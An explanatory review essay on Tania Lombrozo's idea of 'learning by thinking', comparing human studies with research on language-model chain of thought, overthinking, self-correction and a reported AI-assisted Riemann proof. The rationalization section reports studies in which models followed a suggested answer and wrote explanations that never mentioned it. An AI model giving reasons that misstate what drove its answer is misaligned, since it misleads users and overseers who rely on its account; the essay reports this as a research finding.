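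*Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) tested which kind of simplicity people prefer by asking them to diagnose invented diseases on an alien planet. People preferred the explanation with fewer unexplained causes, even when it involved more causes in total. This preference weakened but did not disappear when they had evidence that the other explanation was more likely. Yet Lombrozo reports that when people gave reasons for their choices, they almost never mentioned simplicity and never mentioned the number of unexplained causes. She concludes that explaining uses an unstated premise, roughly that explanations with fewer unexplained causes are more probable.

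But researchers infer this premise from the same choices it is supposed to explain. Chu and Tenenbaum's model accounts for key results of the study using probability alone. One disease that causes two others may be more likely than two diseases that occur together by chance. If people were only judging probability, that would explain why they didn't mention unexplained causes. In addition, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference was strong for some arrangements of causes, modest for others and sometimes reversed. People may still rely on a hidden premise, but it is probably more complicated than the one Lombrozo proposes.

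The tilted cups are better evidence, because people showed what they knew independently of their verbal answers. Most of them answered wrongly when asked, but everyone got it right by acting it out. Schwartz and Black also used rectangular and cone-shaped cups, and with those too, people's judgments were considerably less accurate than their tilting.

Aronowitz and Lombrozo (2020), in *Learning Through Simulation*, show how someone could reach the same conclusion by inference. If a half-full glass is as wide as it is tall, the water reaches the rim at a tilt of 45 degrees, when its surface runs along the glass's diagonal. A glass of the same height but half the width has a steeper diagonal and has to tilt to about 63 degrees. A person who imagines the pouring doesn't need this geometry and may not know where the answer came from. Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that simulation therefore differs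 from ordinary inference, in which the thinker has access to the premises.

Representational extraction seems a fair description of the cups case, since information that guides the hand becomes available for a verbal answer. But it explains less about simulation than about deduction, where the rule also shows *how* the conclusion follows. It doesn't explain how the motor system predicts when water will spill, or why those predictions are reliable.

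Lombrozo's example of a child who checks inside a shoe before putting it on raises a similar difficulty. The child may be copying a parent, but when asked why, the child says there might be spiders. If spiders are why people in the community check their shoes, Lombrozo counts this as learning. But the habit contains no information about spiders, so the child must have drawn on other knowledge to think of them. Extraction explains how a habit can prompt a useful guess, but the guess needs more support before it counts as knowledge.

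### Why think at all?

An ideal learner could draw every conclusion as soon as it had the premises, and would never need to think about the parking lot on Wednesday morning. Lombrozo replies that no real learner has the resources to do this. A person with 1,000 beliefs could combine them in 499,500 pairs, and could then combine the conclusions with one another. Most of the results would be useless, and an early mistake would carry over into later conclusions. Since the learner doesn't know which questions will come up, it makes sense to store the premises and work out conclusions when they are needed.

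The artificial worlds provide some support. The best results came from combining local training with intermediate steps. A model trained on nearly all the variables together, including the pairs it would later be tested on, needed more than three times as much training to match those results by answering directly. Thinking when a question arrives can therefore greatly reduce the training needed beforehand.

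Lombrozo predicts from this argument that the role of LbT in machines should diverge from its role in people as machines overcome the limits on human memory and processing, or work in narrow domains with predictable demands. A system with very reliable memory might just recall an answer that a person would have to reconstruct.

Leading models now routinely reason at length before they answer. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes how they write out hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks. This is consistent with Lombrozo's argument, though it may not seem so at first. The models are general-purpose systems that may face almost any question next, so by her argument they have good reason to think on demand. They have also taken on harder problems, and a machine with far more memory than a person can still have too little to store the answers in advance.

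The prediction is easier to test if the question stays the same. PaLM gained nothing from intermediate steps on the easiest arithmetic, and the small models didn't need them for pairs they had often seen together. Researchers are also trying to cut unnecessary reasoning. The method in *Think Less, Locally* finds points at which a model already has enough to support its answer, then trains it to prefer shorter correct continuations. *When2Think* (2026) also tries to teach models when and how much to reason. So far this fits Lombrozo's view that thinking is worthwhile only when a system cannot answer well without it. Her prediction of divergence is harder to assess because she gives no independent measure of how limited a system is, and without one, almost any amount of thinking could fit the theory.

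### The Riemann hypothesis

Lombrozo's remark in the 2024 paper that LLMs still did worse than people at simple reasoning, including mathematics and logic, is now badly out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

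The proof is a much more impressive example of reasoning to a new conclusion than GPT-4's percentage, but Claude didn't produce it by LbT alone. Alpöge guided the approach until, in a line quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Under Lombrozo's definition, that guidance was new information from outside, as any expert's advice would be.

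The role of computer checking is less clear. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If Claude saw the results of such checks while working, they were outside feedback too, even though they only showed whether the steps followed. The day after the release, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). These later checks played no part in the discovery, but they give other people an excellent reason to accept the result as knowledge.

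Whether this counts as pure LbT depends on where one draws the boundary of the mind. Claude had outside help, but Claude, Alpöge and the proof checker together could reach the result without new observations of the physical world. This was possible because the hypothesis already followed from the axioms of mathematics, though nobody had been able to prove it for 167 years.

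## When thinking misleads, and how the paper was received

Thinking alone can easily lead someone to a false conclusion. Lombrozo accepts that explanation and simulation don't guarantee truth, and that even deduction fails when a premise is false. But she argues that we might expect these processes to be "somewhat reliable", because evolution and experience have shaped them in people and designers have shaped them in machines. She adds that false conclusions can still be useful, as they were for the children whose wrong explanations helped them find the right block.

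This argument supports less than it seems to, because evolution and training adapt a process to particular problems, and success on those is weak evidence that it will work on unfamiliar ones. People's intuitions about motion are good enough for catching a ball, but they also include the mistaken idea of impetus. Lombrozo seems to agree, since she says that a scientist might have to learn when to trust simulations based on intuitive physics. One of the open questions she lists is when learning by thinking misleads people.

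### Rationalization

Rationalization seems to be a problem for Lombrozo's view. People often explain their behaviour by citing beliefs and desires that would make it sensible, but decades of research suggest that these explanations often misstate the real causes. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that rationalizing can still be worthwhile. In Lombrozo's summary, instincts, social norms and habits contain useful information because biological evolution, cultural evolution and reward have shaped them. People can't reason with this information while it exists only as a tendency to act, but inventing a belief that would justify the action puts the information into a form they can reason with.

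The child who checks her shoe and says she is looking for spiders is wrong about why she checked, because she was copying her parents. But she may well be right that spiders hide in shoes, and she can use that belief to infer that she should check her gloves too. If her family brought the habit from a country with dangerous spiders to a city without any, though, she has acquired a false belief.

Language models also give reasons that differ from the real causes of their answers, though Lombrozo doesn't make this comparison. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch among the known failures of reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment that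 put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models often followed the suggestion and wrote explanations that never mentioned it. Cushman's defence is hard to apply here because a suggested answer can be arbitrary, whereas a family habit may have survived because it worked. If the suggested answer is wrong, a plausible explanation makes it more convincing.

### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

Lombrozo's parallel has a practical use if it can predict failures. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, a paper that Lombrozo co-wrote and that appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, looked for tasks on which chain of thought makes models worse. They started with six on which deliberation makes people worse, and compared models' direct answers with their answers after a chain of thought. They expected harm on three of the tasks, and that is where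 they found it. Three models did all of those three:

| Task and measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars, share correct | 87.5% → 64.4% | 65.9% → 67.7% | 70.7% → 62.7% |
| Faces, share correct | 64.0% → 51.2% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 44.0% → 29.6% |
| Rules with exceptions, passes needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |

The first figure in each cell is for direct answers and the second is for chain of thought.

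In the grammar task, hidden rules generate strings of letters, and the learner sees some examples and judges whether new strings fit. People can do this without being able to state the rules. In some but not all studies, asking them to put the rules into words makes them worse at the task. Liu and colleagues built 100 grammars and 4,400 problems, each with 15 valid examples. Half of the test strings were valid, and the other half had one wrong letter. Of the eight models tested with and without chain of thought, seven did worse with it. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

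The larger drop highlighted in the paper's abstract, 36.3 percentage points, is between two different models. On a subset of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered directly, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. The researchers couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they used GPT-4o as the baseline without reasoning. Some of the gap could therefore come from other differences between the models. The 23.1-point drop within GPT-4o is better evidence and is still very large.

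The face task comes from a 1990 study in which people who described a face in words were then worse at recognising it. Liu and colleagues showed models a face and asked them to find the same person among five pictures. They generated the 2,500 faces so that all the people in a problem matched on race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type. A description using only those features would therefore fit all five. All six models did worse with chain of thought, although for one the difference was only two points and could easily be due to chance. That model and another scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

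Lombrozo's theory can explain why describing a face would make it harder to recognize. Thinking may put information into a more usable form, but the new form can also leave out details needed for the task. For example, the description "young, with short brown hair" is easy to reason about but doesn't help tell apart two people who both fit it.

The third task involves rules with exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams and colleagues had people sort vehicles into two categories. In the version Liu and colleagues built for models, one feature indicated the right category for eight vehicles out of ten, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. Learners could classify every vehicle correctly by memorising the plates, but not by relying on that feature. Williams and colleagues found that people who had to explain the categories learned more slowly and made more errors,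 because they kept looking for a general rule. The same tendency had helped people find the foot rule in the robot experiments.

GPT-4o made much the same mistake. It received feedback after every guess, all of which stayed in its context. When it answered directly, it usually had the whole list right by the second or third pass. With chain of thought, it needed 331% more passes on average and often hadn't finished after 15. This was because it got stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score the imperfect rule would give. Chain of thought did as well as direct answering only when the prompt explicitly told the model to match licence plates. The procedures differed in that people explained after feedback, while the models reasoned before each guess.

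### Where the parallel breaks down

Chain of thought had mixed effects on the other three tasks, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in the resources available to people and models.

People get worse at spotting a contradiction if they first have to explain how both statements could be true. But with chain of thought, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of such problems. Liu and colleagues point out that the people in the original study had no training in logic, while models have been trained on a great deal of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model on these problems when answering directly, did worse with chain of thought on two of the three sets, and Claude 3 Opus did worse on all three.

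The second task was a version of the tilted cups, on which people do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Chain of thought made no significant difference to the models' performance. They probably have no experience of movement, so reasoning in words didn't replace a better method.

The third was choosing the best of four apartments. In a 2004 study, people saw 48 statements about the apartments for four seconds each, and chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating. Models had far more statements to consider, but could look back at all of them. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, mainly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

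These explanations are plausible, and Liu and colleagues thought of some of them before running the tests. They also acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models might have removed the effect. To check whether their method finds failures better than chance, they compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from earlier research. In 100,000 random samples of 50 earlier results, none had a larger average drop, and only 11 had as many drops. That is encouraging, but the 50 results come from six tasks, with several similar models tested on each, so they are less independent than the calculation assumes.

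### Overlong reasoning in newer models

More recent studies also find that reasoning can hurt performance, though the effect depends on the task. *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. One benchmark, HiToM, has questions with up to four levels of belief, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the ball is (two levels). OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3% at its highest. On a benchmark with fewer levels, the setting made almost no difference.

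Some of the drop may be due to a limit on output length. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens (pieces of text), or roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever they could. The wrong answers of another model, DeepSeek-R1, were concentrated at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. If the cap applied to that model, some of those answers may have been unfinished rather than badly reasoned. Unfinished answers could also explain why a small Qwen model improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. A moderate amount of reasoning did help, since chain-of-thought prompting raised the scores of models that don't normally reason at length.

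*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect on a much simpler task, recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B got 95.2% right without its reasoning mode and 88.6% with it. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on the easier tasks, and reasoning helped DeepSeek-R1-32B on several. These are small models with public weights, and Gong and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier, so neither study shows how often the strongest models of late 2026 lose accuracy by reasoning too long.

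### Objections to the machine cases

Lombrozo's opening example, in which GPT-4 corrects its answer about a percentage, may be unusually favourable. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) reports that models without outside feedback often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

Later results point the same way. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted unhelpful text into models' reasoning. When asked, most models could identify a passage about photosynthesis as unhelpful for a question about polynomials. But when such a passage appeared in their own reasoning, they tended to continue it, and larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant passages. The models were also poor at recognising mistakes in reasoning that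 addressed the right question. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably with those mistakes, but the models still did worse than when they started from scratch.

Hu and colleagues report that a reasoning model mostly confirms its first answer when it reviews its work. But training on examples that include such reviews makes the first answer more accurate.

These findings seriously undermine the idea that models can reliably correct themselves, but they do less to weaken the case for reasoning before answering. Besides rereading its answer, GPT-4 had done a new calculation, which gave it something to compare the answer with. People aren't very good at reviewing their own reasoning either. Trouche and colleagues found that participants evaluated their own arguments more accurately when they mistook them for someone else's.

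A separate objection is that an LLM can reach a better answer in its context without any change to its weights. Lombrozo's broad definition of learning allows for this, but people often remember what they have worked out automatically, while an LLM keeps the result only if someone saves the text or trains the model on it.

Training on generated text can have lasting effects. Han and colleagues cite Self-Instruct, a method that expanded 175 example tasks into about 52,000 and improved a model's score on an instruction-following test by 33 percentage points. Results can also be stored outside the weights. Voyager, an LLM agent that plays *Minecraft*, saves programs that work and reuses them in new worlds. But it finds out which programs work partly by running them in the game, so much of what it learns comes from observation.

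Lombrozo leaves open whether LLMs think or only mimic thinking. Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that imitation can be enough. They hold that a model is reasoning when it writes out steps, tests them and uses them to solve a problem, even if its lack of common sense and contact with the world makes the reasoning brittle. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell puts more weight on the differences between AI and human thinking. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, which researchers don't yet have adequate methods to measure.

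Both could be right, since an alien process might still be a kind of reasoning. For Lombrozo's parallel, it matters more whether the written steps contribute to the answer. They seem to have helped LaMDA, which benefited from reasoning in words but not from a row of dots. But in the experiment with suggested answers, the written reasons often left out what had influenced the model.

### Han, Zhang and Yang's framework

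In November 2026, Han and colleagues published the most detailed response to Lombrozo's argument from researchers outside her group. They praise her for discussing natural and artificial minds together, but complain that she doesn't take the comparison as far as specific LLM mechanisms. They propose four:

| Mechanism | Examples in LLMs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective reasoning | Chain of thought; criticising and revising a draft | An early error spreads through later steps |
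| Internal simulation | Exploring several lines of reasoning; taking the most common of many answers | The lines contradict one another, or there are too many to explore |
| Synthetic memory formation | Training on text the model has generated | Errors enter the weights, and outputs become less varied |
| Conceptual self-organization | Changes in the model's representations during training | New learning erases old abilities, or concepts drift from their intended meaning |

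Reflective reasoning and internal simulation produce new ideas, and the other two make the results last. The framework therefore distinguishes a better answer from a lasting change more clearly than Lombrozo's does. Han and colleagues cite the puzzle of making 24 from four numbers as an example of internal simulation. GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles with ordinary chain of thought and 74% when it could explore and compare several partial solutions.

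They trace the failures to four asymmetries between LLMs and people. An LLM uses the same weights to produce an answer and to check it, so the check tends to miss the same errors, whereas people's monitoring of their own thinking is at least partly separate. An LLM can also train on its own output without outside correction, while perception and other people keep correcting human beliefs. People simulate events using what they know from seeing and moving, but LLMs do it in words. The last asymmetry is in efficiency. One LLM method samples 40 answers to each problem, which takes roughly 40 times the computation, while limited time and computation have pushed people towards efficient shortcuts.

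Han and colleagues' complaint about Lombrozo is only partly fair. She does discuss one fairly specific mechanism, chaining associations between things that appear close together in training text. And they mostly list methods for prompting or training a model, which don't show what happens inside it.

They conclude that learning by thinking is reliable, in people and machines, only when it stays connected to outside signals. If so, the pure cases that interest Lombrozo most would be the least reliable. This conclusion seems too strong for single answers, because taking the most common of many answers improves performance in mathematics without any outside check. It is more convincing for repeated training on a model's own output, where errors can build up.

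The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments, but it makes testable predictions. One is that reviewing an answer will help more when the model can see the result of an outside check, such as running its code, than when it has only its own criticism. Another is that models will do worse on problems about physical objects than on abstract problems with the same logical structure, and that sampling more answers won't remove the difference. The paper discloses that its authors used Anthropic's Claude to help draft it, including candidate versions of its theory and predictions.

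### Press and podcast coverage

Cell Press, which publishes *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, promoted Lombrozo's paper with a press release, and news coverage stayed close to it. ETV Bharat's *AI Could Be Capable Of 'Learning By Thinking', Say Researchers* (2024), a Press Trust of India story from 21 September, quotes only Lombrozo. She gives everyday examples, such as discovering gaps in your knowledge while explaining a microwave to a child, and refers cautiously to "what looks like learning by thinking in AI". The story mentions that AI may only be mimicking thought. Deccan Herald used the same headline that day.

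Many Minds (2025), a podcast hosted by Kensy Cooperrider, covered the subject at greater length in an interview with Lombrozo released on 9 January. Cooperrider and Lombrozo discussed the four processes, rationalization, whether animals learn by thinking, and whether people also learn by writing and talking. The episode's notes link to Liu and colleagues' study and the 2024 review.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts* also covered both papers before the study with Liu was published. In it, Lombrozo says that after reasoning something through in words, "you think you've achieved some new understanding, but you're actually wrong", and that this happens to both people and AI.
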